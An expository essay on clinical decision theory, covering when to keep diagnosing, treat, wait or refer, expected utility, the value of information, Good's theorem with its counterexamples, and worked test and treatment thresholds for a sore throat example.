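# When to Stop Analysing a Problem and Act, or Leave the Decision to Someone Else

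## Diagnosis, remediation and the choice of when to stop

Anyone who studies a problem in order to fix it must at some point stop and either act or leave the decision to someone else. Doctors face this choice many times a day. Suppose a woman comes in with a sore throat and a fever. She may have a streptococcal infection, which an antibiotic would treat, or a virus, in which case the antibiotic would give her only side effects. The doctor can look at her throat, ask how long she has been ill and take a swab, but none of this treats her, and the doctor must eventually decide whether to prescribe, usually without being certain. *How do physicians decide to treat*, an empirical study of such choices, also gives the example of a sore throat, which a doctor may reasonably treat once she thinks infection is likely enough for the drug's benefits to outweigh its harms.

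Diagnosis changes what one believes about a problem, through observing, testing and reasoning, while remediation changes the problem itself, through treating, repairing or reversing. The distinction applies to a car or a computer as well as to a sore throat. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) separates pure observation from repair actions, such as replacing the batteries or rebooting the machine, and counts troubleshooting as finished when the system works again, rather than when the fault is found.

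Some actions both diagnose a problem and fix it. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, discuss a computer that will not print. A corrupt printer driver file is hard to detect by inspection, but anyone can reinstall the file and try again. If the page then prints, reinstalling the file has both fixed the fault and shown where it was.

### Why a better diagnosis is not enough

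Breese and Heckerman criticise automated diagnosis for traditionally aiming to find the set of faults that would explain the symptoms. The owner of the device wants it to work, at the lowest cost in time and money, and this aim changes what to do first. Suppose that exactly one part has failed and that the cost of checking each part doesn't depend on what has already been checked. Breese and Heckerman show that the plan with the lowest average cost checks the parts in descending order of the probability that each is at fault divided by the cost of checking it. A part with a 20% chance of being at fault that costs 1 to check (a ratio of 0.2) therefore comes before a part with a 50% chance that costs 5 (a ratio of 0.1), even though the second part is more likely to be at fault.

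*Some Experiments with Real-Time Decision Algorithms* (D'Ambrosio and Burgess, 2013) describes a program that maintains a small digital circuit while the circuit runs. Probing a point in the circuit costs 1, replacing a component costs 3, and each time step with a fault present costs 1. The program's goal is to keep the total cost low. It gets no reward for correctly identifying the failed component, so it should replace a suspect component outright if that costs less than confirming the fault first.

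Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, hold that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. A text from the National Academies Press gives an example where the result probably would not. The probability of disease is 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and still 0.76 after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 would treat after either result, so the test gives her more information but doesn't change the patient's care.

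Boyles and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a confirmed diagnosis may have a value of its own. A patient who has seen a positive result may be more willing to finish a long and unpleasant course of drugs, the doctor can cancel tests for other causes, and researchers get cleaner data, which helps them find better treatments for other people. But each of these benefits depends on what somebody does after the diagnosis. The objection is therefore a good reason to count more consequences than the prescription alone, but it does not show that belief has practical value apart from all consequences. The patient may also simply want to know what is wrong, and since she cares about knowing, it can be counted as an outcome like any other.

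### Four options

At any moment the doctor can analyse further, act, defer, or wait and watch.

The classic medical paper on the problem, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), gives the physician only three options: withhold treatment, test, or treat. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which deals with clinics in rural Burkina Faso, argues for broadening the decision to include sending the patient to a higher level of care or telling her that she has an untreatable disease. Referring a patient in this way is a form of deferring, which means leaving a decision to another person or body. The equivalent in engineering is a service call. Breese and Heckerman mention that one can be added to their model, with a fixed charge for repairing any fault in the device. Calling the engineer is then the right action when every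 other action costs more on average.

A doctor who waits and watches learns from how the illness develops and can still treat it later, though this is easy to mistake for doing nothing. Russell, Boswell and colleagues (2024), in *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*, studied recordings of British general practitioners at work and found that they often used this "test of time". One patient had a red shin after a fall. The redness could have been inflammation from the knock or the start of an infection, so the doctor pointed out where it was and asked the patient to watch whether it spread.

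A wait of this kind needs a sign to look for and a date to come back, but doctors often leave out the date. In just over half of the cases that Russell and colleagues coded, the doctor gave no timescale. In *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients’ and physicians’ perceptions*, a study of malpractice claims in general practice, doctors defended time as a diagnostic tool, while patients complained that they had not always been told when to return, and that this had contributed to late or missed diagnoses. Malpractice claims are a sample of cases that went badly, so they can show one way in which waiting fails, but not how often it fails.

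### Probability, utility and expected utility

To compare these options one needs to say how likely the possible outcomes are and how much each of them matters.

Probability here means a degree of belief. A doctor who puts the probability of infection at 0.3 expects about 30 in every 100 patients who look like this one to have it. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is or, on the reading most decision theorists now favour, for how strongly someone prefers it. Utility is not money, and it need not be selfish: a doctor can take the patient's good as the thing to measure. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if one performs the act:

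EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o given A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the order of preference would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so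 the walker should leave it at home. The right choice therefore depends on how much better some outcomes are than others, as well as on their order. The choice of zero point does not matter, because adding the same amount to every utility never changes which act is best.

This is a theory of how people ought to choose, and people often choose otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing view but lists four challenges to it, which are infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Imprecise probabilities are the most likely of these to trouble a doctor on an ordinary day. She may not be able to tell a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.2, and Boyles and colleagues report that clinicians' estimates for tuberculous meningitis vary considerably with their experience. Exact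 figures in a case like the sore throat show how the parts fit together, but they should not be read as measurements.

Suppose the doctor puts the probability of infection at 0.3. Treating the patient gains 8 units if she is infected and loses 2 if she is not, because of the side effects and inconvenience. Not treating her scores 0.

| | Infected (probability 0.3) | Not infected (probability 0.7) |
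|---|---|---|
| Treat now | +8 | −2 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 |

The zero for an infected patient who goes without treatment may look wrong, since an untreated infection is plainly bad. It comes from the way of keeping accounts. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the standard method: the benefit of treatment is the difference that treating makes to someone with the disease, and the harm is the difference that it makes to someone without it. Each score in the table is therefore a change from what would have happened without treatment. Say that on a scale of general health an infected patient would be at 60 without the drug and 68 with it, and a healthy one at 100 without it and 98 with it. Treating then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 68 + 0.7 × 98 = 89, and not treating has 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88. The table gives the same gap of one unit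 with less arithmetic:

0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0

The shortcut is safe because the prescription doesn't affect whether the patient already has the infection, so the same 88 appears on both sides and cancels. Treating now is worth 1.0 unit. If the doctor treated a hundred such patients, about 30 would gain 8 units each and about 70 would lose 2 each, for a net gain of 100 units.

The patient probably has no infection, by more than two to one, but treating her is still better than not treating her. Probability alone does not settle whether to treat. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when they think it not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. The utilities are also not the doctor's to make up. Djulbegovic and colleagues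 add a term to the model for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A patient who dreaded the side effects would put the loss well above 2, and if she put it high enough, a 30% chance of infection would no longer justify treating her.

The doctor can also use a test that detects 90% of infected patients and is negative for 80% of healthy ones. Its financial cost, discomfort and delay add up to a loss of 0.2 units. Whether the test is worth that loss depends on how often its result would change the treatment. "Do not treat" in the table means sending the patient home without follow-up. Waiting and watching would need its own score, because it keeps later treatment possible but gives an infection time to spread.

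### Three reasons to turn to someone else

A doctor who calls someone instead of writing a prescription may lack a fact, competence or authority. The three cases look the same to an observer because in each she stops and asks.

Suppose a doctor does not know whether her patient is allergic to penicillin. The patient cannot remember, but the patient's previous surgery has it on file. Under *Good medical practice*, published by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, a doctor may prescribe only with adequate knowledge of the patient's health. So she rings the surgery, gets the answer and decides. The call is part of diagnosis, and she has not deferred, because she still made the decision herself.

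Suppose instead that the patient had a kidney transplant last year and takes drugs that suppress her immune system. The doctor has the full list of drugs and every test result, but still cannot judge well which antibiotic is safe or how aggressive the treatment should be. A transplant specialist could do so with the same file. The doctor lacks competence, the ability to decide a matter well. The GMC requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, and to refer a patient to another suitably qualified practitioner when this serves the patient's needs. Handing over the case also takes some work. Under the GMC's *Delegation and referral*, the doctor explains to the patient why a colleague will take over part or all of her care, and tells the colleague the relevant history and the purpose of the transfer.

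Now suppose that the doctor has every relevant fact and all the skill needed. Treatment is clearly the better option, but the patient, an adult who understands what she has heard, refuses it. The doctor lacks authority, which is the right to decide a matter whether or not one would decide it well. Wherever that right comes from, it does not come from the calculation. The figure of 1.0 measures how good treatment would be for her, which doesn't settle who may choose it.

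One can tell these cases apart by imagining that the doctor had more information or training. She would no longer need the other surgery if she knew about the allergy, or the specialist if she had trained for ten years in transplant medicine. She still would not be entitled to overrule the patient, however much she knew.

Confusing these cases leads to asking the wrong person. A second opinion from a professor of infectious disease would make the doctor more confident that the patient is mistaken, but the patient would still be free to refuse. If the doctor asks the patient to pick the antibiotic, she gets permission when she needed knowledge of pharmacology. The cases are easy to confuse because one person often has both knowledge and authority. The patient knows facts about her own history and has the right to refuse. A senior doctor who supervises a trainee usually knows more than the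 trainee and can also sign off her decisions. The GMC ties the level of supervision to a doctor's role as well as to her knowledge and skill, so a trainee may learn to judge sore throats as well as her supervisor does and still need her supervisor's approval.

The doctor treating the woman with the sore throat can now ask whether any swab result would change the prescription, and whether the chance of that is worth 0.2. She can also ask how low the probability of infection would have to be before sending the patient home became the better choice, and how much harm an hour of further thought would do if the patient is getting worse. If she is considering phoning someone, she can ask whether that person has a fact she lacks, would decide better, or has a right to decide that she does not have.

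## What further information is worth

To decide whether the swab is worth its cost of 0.2 units, the doctor must compare the best she can do now with the best she can expect to do after seeing the result. The difference, before subtracting the cost, is the value of information.

The value of information is easiest to work out for an imaginary test that never makes a mistake. With such a test, the doctor would treat the 30 patients in every hundred who are infected, for a gain of 8 units each, and send the other 70 home. That averages 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 units per patient. Treating everyone without a test averages 1.0, so perfect information is worth 1.4 units per patient. The gain comes entirely from the 70 uninfected patients, who each avoid a loss of 2 units.

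The general formula is:

Value of perfect information = Σ_s P(s) × max_a U(a, s) − max_a Σ_s P(s) × U(a, s)

Here s is the state of the world (infected or not infected), a is an act, and max_a means choosing the act with the highest figure. In the first term, the doctor learns the state before choosing, so she can choose a different act for each state. In the second, she has to choose one act for both states.

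No real test can be worth more than a perfect one, so the doctor can turn down any test that costs more than 1.4 units without asking how accurate it is. For a cheaper test she does need to know the accuracy. The swab detects 90% of infected patients and is negative for 80% of healthy ones, so a hundred patients like this one would divide as follows:

| Swab result | Infected | Not infected | Probability of infection | Better act |
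|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 27 | 14 | 0.66 | Treat |
| Negative | 3 | 56 | 0.05 | Do not treat |

Treating only the patients with a positive result gains 27 × 8 − 14 × 2 = 188 units per hundred, or 1.88 per patient. That is 0.88 more than treating everyone, and 0.68 more after the cost of the swab, so the doctor should take it. The formula for an imperfect test, with e ranging over its possible results, is:

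Value of information = Σ_e P(e) × max_a Σ_s P(s | e) × U(a, s) − max_a Σ_s P(s) × U(a, s)

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this kind of calculation for statistical samples in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard applied it to decisions more generally in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Decision analysts often express the value of information as the most someone would pay for it. Subtracting one expected payoff from another gives that amount only if the person is neutral towards financial risk. The doctor avoids this problem by measuring benefits and drawbacks in the same units of utility.

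### Results that cannot change the decision

Suppose several people in the woman's office have the infection, so the doctor puts the probability that she has it at 0.7. Treating her at once is now worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5.0 units. Perfect information would raise this to 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 units, so the information is worth 0.6 units.

The swab, however, is worth nothing. Out of a hundred such patients, 31 would test negative, and 7 of those 31 would be infected, a probability of 0.226. Treating at that probability is still slightly better than not treating, by 0.226 × 8 − 0.774 × 2 = 0.26 units. The doctor would therefore treat after either result, as she would have without the swab, and the swab would leave the patient 0.2 units worse off. A test is worth doing only when the probability of infection beforehand is within some range, and 0.7 is outside the range for this swab.

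Without the swab, the doctor could guess correctly whether the patient was infected 70% of the time in both cases, by guessing "not infected" at 0.3 and "infected" at 0.7. If she followed the swab, she would be right 83% of the time at 0.3 and 87% of the time at 0.7. The swab therefore improves her guess more at 0.7, even though it is useless there for deciding on treatment. Howard objected on similar grounds to measuring information by probabilities alone, since such a measure leaves out what is at stake. The value of a test depends on whether some result would lead the doctor to a different act, how likely that result is, and how much better the different act would be given that result.

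But a test should be judged together with any that might follow it. Suppose the doctor could take a second swab, and the two swabs' errors are independent. Two negative results would lower the probability of infection from 0.7 to about 0.035, and she should then send the patient home. If she takes the second swab only when the first is negative, the plan is worth 0.33 units and costs 0.26 on average, so it is just worth following even though one swab by itself is not. If the errors have a common cause, such as something unusual about the patient's throat, the second swab adds less. A result is worthless for a decision when it could not change what the doctor does, either alone or combined with whatever she might learn next.

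### Good's theorem

Apart from its cost, the swab at worst made no difference at 0.7. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free evidence cannot make the expected outcome of a decision worse.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle that Good wanted to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone thinking of betting on a horse. She could work out its chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact together with everything else she knows about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each figure is correct relative to the evidence behind it, so the puzzle is why she should prefer to base her bet on the second figure.

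Good answered that she can expect to do better with more evidence, and never worse. Others had seen this before him. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by L. J. Savage, and adds that Good acknowledged the influence of Raiffa and Schlaifer.

The theorem compares choosing now with looking first and then choosing from the same acts. Good's argument needs these premises:

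1. The agent has one exact probability for each state and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
2. After learning a result she will update by conditionalisation, which means that her new probability for each state will be the one she previously gave it on the supposition of that result. She will then choose by expected utility again, and she knows all this in advance.
3. The possible results exclude one another and between them cover every case, and she will learn for certain which one is true.
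4. Looking is free: it costs no money, time or opportunity, and leaves the available acts and the utilities of their outcomes as they were.
5. Looking does not affect the facts on which the success of her acts depends.

The table below illustrates the proof with the swab at 0.3, splitting each act's expected utility by the swab's result.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1.88 | −0.88 | 1.00 |
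| Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who chooses without looking has to pick a row, and the best she can get is the larger total, 1.00. If she looks first, she can pick the best entry in each column, which gives 1.88 + 0 = 1.88. The second method can never do worse, whatever the numbers are, because the best entry in a column is at least as large as the entry that any given row has there. In symbols, if f(a, e) is the probability of result e multiplied by the expected utility of act a given e, then

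Σ_e max_a f(a, e) ≥ max_a Σ_e f(a, e)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. They are equal only when the same act is among the best after every possible result, as with the swab at 0.7.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can give each state its own tax regime instead of imposing one on them all. The government cannot lose by having this option, because it can still give every state the same regime.

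The guarantee applies to expected utility, so a particular patient may still be worse off with the swab. Of the hundred patients with a 0.3 probability of infection, three are infected but test negative. They go untreated, though a doctor without a swab would have treated them, and they lose 24 units in total. The 56 healthy patients who test negative gain 112 units by avoiding the drug, so the swab is worth a net 88 units to the hundred patients.

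Good did not show that one should look at everything before acting. Even so, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The inequality is beyond dispute, so any counterexample must violate one of the theorem's premises.

### Looking that is not free

The most common drawback of testing in medicine is delay. Suppose that the swab is free, but the laboratory takes several days, and by then the drug would do an infected patient only 4 units of good instead of 8. If the probability of infection is 0.3, waiting for the result is worth 0.27 × 4 − 0.14 × 2 = 0.8 units, while treating at once is worth 1.0, so the doctor should not wait. This does not contradict Good, because he assumed that the acts stay the same, and treating on Friday is a different act from treating on Monday.

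Knowledge can also make an outcome worse. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) imagine someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk when a friend offers to tell her who did it. She has good reason to refuse, because the book is less enjoyable if she knows the answer. Although the friend asks for no money, here too the evidence is not free in Good's sense, since it lowers the utility of reading the book.

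Other people may react to what someone has learned, or just to the fact that she has learned it. Suppose a river is about to flood one of two neighbouring farms, each equally likely, and destroy its whole harvest. Either farmer would be 5 units worse off if she lost half her harvest and 20 units worse off if she lost all of it, because she would have nothing to live on. If neither knows which farm will flood, they can agree to share the loss, and each loses 5 units for certain.

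Now one of them can look at a free, perfectly reliable forecast, and her neighbour will know that she has looked. He should then refuse any offer she makes to share, because she would make the offer only if her own farm was about to flood. She is left with an even chance of losing nothing or losing 20, an expected loss of 10. The forecast has made her 5 units worse off, although she understood it perfectly and chose sensibly throughout. It would have helped her if she could have looked in secret. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described how public information can destroy opportunities to insure.

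Defenders of Good can rightly say that all these cases fall outside the theorem, but this means the theorem applies to fewer real decisions than it first seems to. Bradley and Steele also consider a stricter definition, on which evidence is free only when the agent would not pay to avoid it. This would make it trivially true that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence. They reject this definition because they find Good's own intuitive and think it suits a wide range of decision theories.

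### Risk aversion

Some people care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. Buchak (2010) argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that, for them, looking for more evidence before a decision is irrational as a means to their ends when the risk that the evidence will mislead them outweighs the prospect that it will help.

Ahmed and Salow give an example based on the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices that conflicts with expected utility theory. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. The table gives a person's final wealth, in millions of dollars, under four gambles.

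| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, since both will probably pay nothing and A has the bigger prize. But most also prefer D to C, since D makes them millionaires for certain. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the choice between C and D is the same as the choice between A and B, except that both gambles now pay 1 million on the numbers from 12 to 100. A prize that both gambles share should make no difference to the choice.

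Someone with these preferences should refuse free evidence in at least one of the two choices. Suppose she has to choose between C and D, and can first find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, C and D both pay 1 million and her choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, she must choose between a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million and a certain 1 million. If she would take the chance, looking first leaves her with the same prospects as C, which she likes less than D, so she would pay something not to look. If she would take the certain million, looking does no harm in the choice between C and D, but in the choice between A and B it would leave her with B, which she likes less than A.

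The tax comparison helps explain this. A government that cares about equality across the whole country may do badly if it chooses the best tax regime for each state separately, because it then sets each regime without considering incomes in the other states. Similarly, someone who has learned that the number is 11 or below no longer gives any weight to the security that D offered across all hundred numbers.

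The usual reply is that her preferences are irrational, and that her willingness to pay for ignorance is a sign of this. A bookmaker who knew her preferences could charge her a dollar to withhold the information and then give her D, which she could have had for nothing. Ahmed and Salow mention two answers: such bookmakers hardly exist, and D was never really available for nothing to someone who knew she would abandon it after looking. They also point out that one cannot defend expected utility theory by appealing to the value of free evidence, since the dispute is about whether free evidence is always valuable. They claim only that the risk-averse person is not obviously wrong. That seems fair, and it means we can rely on Good's theorem only as far as we can justify ruling out this kind of risk aversion.

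### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that a rational person who cannot give an exact probability can have a set of probabilities instead. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such a person may in effect accept a loss to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele work through an example of this.

Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Between them they contain ten black and ten white marbles, but nobody has any idea how these are divided. Someone will flip a fair coin to choose an urn, then draw a marble from it. A bet gains 3 units of utility if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is 0.5, so the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the agent should take it.

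She can also find out for free which urn the coin has selected. If it is X, the urn might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so her probability for black widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1, and the expected utility of the bet now runs from −1 to 3. The same happens if the urn is Y.

Her next choice depends on her rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities. One proposed rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. She then turns down the bet after learning either answer, because its lowest expected utility is −1 and refusing scores 0. If she can foresee this, she expects 0 from looking and 1 from not looking, so she would give up anything less than 1 unit to stay ignorant.

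Bradley and Steele reply with a more permissive rule, which forbids an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability in the set. They prove that this rule always permits looking at free evidence. It may also permit paying to avoid the evidence, but it never requires doing so. They liken the agent to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities. Every member would want to look if she alone were to decide afterwards, because Good's theorem applies to her. But the whole committee will decide, and she cannot be sure that it will use the information as she would.

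This keeps much of the theorem but loses its most useful part, which is the guarantee, for an agent with exact probabilities, that looking is at least as good as not looking. An agent with imprecise probabilities knows only that looking is allowed. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

### Evidence one may misread

Evidence can be valuable even when it is uncertain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to agents who learn nothing for certain and update by Richard Jeffrey's rule. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to another method, which represents uncertain evidence by how much more likely it would be on one hypothesis than on another. A doctor can therefore expect to gain from looking at a faint line on a test strip, provided she gives it the right weight.

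An agent may give new information the wrong weight. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example, whose patient has a 0.7 probability of infection, believes that the swab misses only 1% of infections when it really misses 10%. After a negative result she would put the probability of infection at 0.03 and send the patient home, though the correct figure is 0.226 and the patient should have the drug. She would calculate that the swab is worth 0.42 units, but even a free swab would lower the average outcome from 5.0 to 4.92. Good's theorem concerns what an agent expects given her own probabilities, so it doesn't rule out harm from an error she doesn't know about. A supervisor who knew that a trainee trusted negative swabs too much could reasonably prefer the trainee not to take one.

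Ahmed and Salow argue that looking can be a bad idea even for someone who knows exactly how her evidence works. Their example is a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If the hand is at 52, she learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53.

Someone offers her two bets, each costing 60 cents. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays a dollar if it is at an even number. Without looking, she gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and declines both. If she looks when the hand is at 52, two of the three positions she cannot rule out are odd, so she gives "odd" a two-thirds chance and buys that bet, which loses. If the hand is at an odd number, she buys the bet on even. She therefore always loses 60 cents if she looks, and she can work this out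 beforehand.

An obvious objection is that she could work out the hand's exact position. If she knows that she has narrowed it down to 51, 52 and 53, she can infer that the hand is at 52, because only that position would leave her with those three. Ahmed and Salow answer that she does not know exactly which positions she has narrowed it down to. If she did, she could read the position precisely, which a glance does not allow. They accept that this account of perception is open to dispute.

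Another objection is that she would surely think the middle position by far the most likely. If she gave 52 a probability of 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each, she would bet on even and win. Ahmed and Salow agree, but show that with suitably priced bets the problem returns whenever each neighbour gets more than 0.25. The clock case shows that premise 3, that one learns exactly which of several exclusive results is true, is a substantial assumption. The case is contrived, though, and doesn't suggest that people should generally avoid looking at things.

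Ahmed and Salow replace Good's principle with a weaker one, that a rational agent who can freely make her act depend on the answer to a question will do so. The dependence may be trivial, since she may choose the same act for every answer. If the person at the clock could program a machine to read the hand exactly and place the right bet, she would gain 40 cents every time without learning the position herself. The agent with the urns could likewise resolve to take the bet whichever urn the coin selects, and if she could keep to that, looking would not leave her worse off. For a doctor, the nearest equivalent is to decide, before taking a swab, what she will do after each result. If she would do the same thing after either result, and no further test would change that, she doesn't need the swab.

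### Knowledge for its own sake

All of this measures information by its effect on a choice between acts. Many people also think that knowing the truth is better than not knowing it, whatever one does with it. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) treats these separately, as the pragmatic and the epistemic value of gathering evidence.

Epistemic value can also be measured. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the gap between someone's probability and the truth (1 if the patient is infected, 0 if not). When the doctor puts the probability at 0.7, her expected inaccuracy is 0.21, and the swab would reduce it to 0.11. So a swab that has no value for choosing a treatment would still bring the doctor's beliefs closer to the truth on average. Good's proof also applies here if we treat adopting a probability as the act and its accuracy as the utility. Schurz,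 in *The requirement of total evidence*, draws on the proof to justify, on epistemic grounds, the requirement that people base their degrees of belief on all their evidence.

Buchak suggests that the two kinds of value can conflict, so that a risk-averse person who refuses free evidence may be serving her ends while failing as an inquirer. This would explain why her refusal seems odd even to people who accept her preferences. Ahmed and Salow report that some philosophers dispute this explanation, arguing that anyone who accepts risk aversion in action cannot consistently condemn it in inquiry.

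Even if knowledge is good in itself, more of it is not always worth seeking. The doctor could learn how many tiles are on the surgery ceiling by counting them, but nobody thinks she should do this while a patient waits. Anyone who appeals to the value of knowledge has to say how much the particular knowledge is worth, and to whom. With the swab at 0.7, the doctor would get the satisfaction of a more accurate belief at the expense of the patient's discomfort. But if knowing what is wrong is worth more than 0.2 units to the patient, that is reason enough to take the swab.

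## Thresholds for testing and for treating

The swab was worth taking when the probability of infection was 0.3 but had no value when it was 0.7. A doctor who sees several sore throats a day can calculate in advance the probabilities at which the best choice changes from sending the patient home to taking a swab, and from taking a swab to treating immediately. She then only has to judge where each patient's probability falls relative to these two thresholds.

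Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derived these points in two papers. The first, from 1975, deals with a doctor who has no tests left and must decide whether to treat. Their example, as Boyles and colleagues report, was a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen who might need an operation for appendicitis. The second, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, adds the option of testing.

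### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability of infection, B the benefit of treating someone who is infected, and H the harm of treating someone who is not. Treating is worth p × B − (1 − p) × H, and not treating is worth 0. The two are equal when p × B = (1 − p) × H, which gives

Treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

For the sore throat this is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2. A doctor without a swab should treat above 0.2 and send the patient home below it. Only the ratio of benefit to harm matters, so a drug with ten times the benefit and ten times the harm would have the same threshold.

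At a probability of 0.2, one patient in five gains 8 units and the other four lose 2 each, so the gains and losses balance.

### The testing range

The swab replaces this single threshold with two. When the probability is below 0.2, a doctor without a swab would send everyone home, so the swab can help only by finding infections she would have left untreated. It finds 90% of them, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 units per infected patient. It is also wrongly positive for 20% of healthy patients, who then take the drug for nothing, at a loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units per healthy patient. The swab itself costs everyone 0.2. It breaks even when

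p × 7.2 = (1 − p) × 0.4 + 0.2

which gives p = 0.6 / 7.6 = 0.079.

When the probability is above 0.2, a doctor without a swab would treat everyone, so the swab can help only by sparing healthy patients the drug. It does this for 80% of them, saving 1.6 units per healthy patient, but it misses 10% of infections, losing 0.8 units per infected patient. It now breaks even when

(1 − p) × 1.6 = p × 0.8 + 0.2

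which gives p = 1.4 / 2.4 = 0.583.

The doctor should therefore send the patient home if the probability is below 0.079, treat her at once if it is above 0.583, and take a swab in between. To write this generally, let Se be the test's sensitivity (the share of infected patients who test positive), Sp its specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative) and c its cost:

Lower limit = ((1 − Sp) × H + c) / ((1 − Sp) × H + Se × B)

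Upper limit = (Sp × H − c) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B)

Pauker and Kassirer call the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper limit the test-treatment threshold.

### What moves the thresholds

The table changes one feature of the sore throat case at a time.

| Change | Treatment threshold | Testing range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.079 to 0.583 |
| Treatment does 4 units of harm, not 2 | 0.33 | 0.125 to 0.750 |
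| Swab detects 99% of infections, not 90% | 0.20 | 0.072 to 0.833 |
| Swab is negative for 98% of healthy patients, not 80% | 0.20 | 0.033 to 0.638 |
| Swab costs 0.5 units, not 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.118 to 0.458 |

A more harmful drug raises all three figures, because the doctor should be surer of the infection before prescribing it. A more beneficial drug lowers them. The accuracy and cost of the swab do not affect the treatment threshold, which assumes that there is no test.

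Better sensitivity mainly raises the upper limit, because a doctor inclined to treat can trust a negative result more. Better specificity mainly lowers the lower limit, because a doctor inclined to send the patient home can trust a positive result more. A higher cost narrows the range from both ends. The swab is most valuable at the treatment threshold, where it is worth 1.12 units before its cost. If the swab cost more than that, the range would disappear and the doctor should never use the test.

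Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, discuss the European Society of Cardiology's 2013 advice to test patients for coronary artery disease only if their probability of disease was between 15% and 85%. The society reasoned that the available non-invasive tests were wrong about 15% of the time, so outside this range a doctor would make fewer mistakes without one. They point out that this ignores the cost of the test and implicitly assumes that failing to treat a sick patient is exactly as bad as treating a healthy one. With H = B and c = 0, the formulas do give 0.15 and 0.85. If the treatment did four times as much good as harm, as in the sore throat case, the range for the same free test would be about 0.04 to 0.59.

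### Testing more than once

These limits assume that the doctor will take one swab and then decide. For the patient at 0.7, that assumption makes the doctor stop too early. Although a single swab is not worthwhile, a swab that will be repeated if negative is, because a negative result lowers the probability to 0.226, well inside the range where a second swab is worth taking.

Under this plan she treats after any positive result. If the errors of the two swabs are independent, both will miss an infection only 1% of the time, and both will be negative for 64% of healthy patients. Compared with treating everyone, the plan saves healthy patients 0.3 × 0.64 × 2 = 0.384 units and loses 0.7 × 0.01 × 8 = 0.056 units through missed infections, a net gain of 0.328 units before the cost of the swabs. The first swab always costs 0.2 units, and she needs the second only after a negative result, which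 has a probability of 0.31, so the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.262 units. The plan therefore leaves the patient 0.066 units better off than treating at once.

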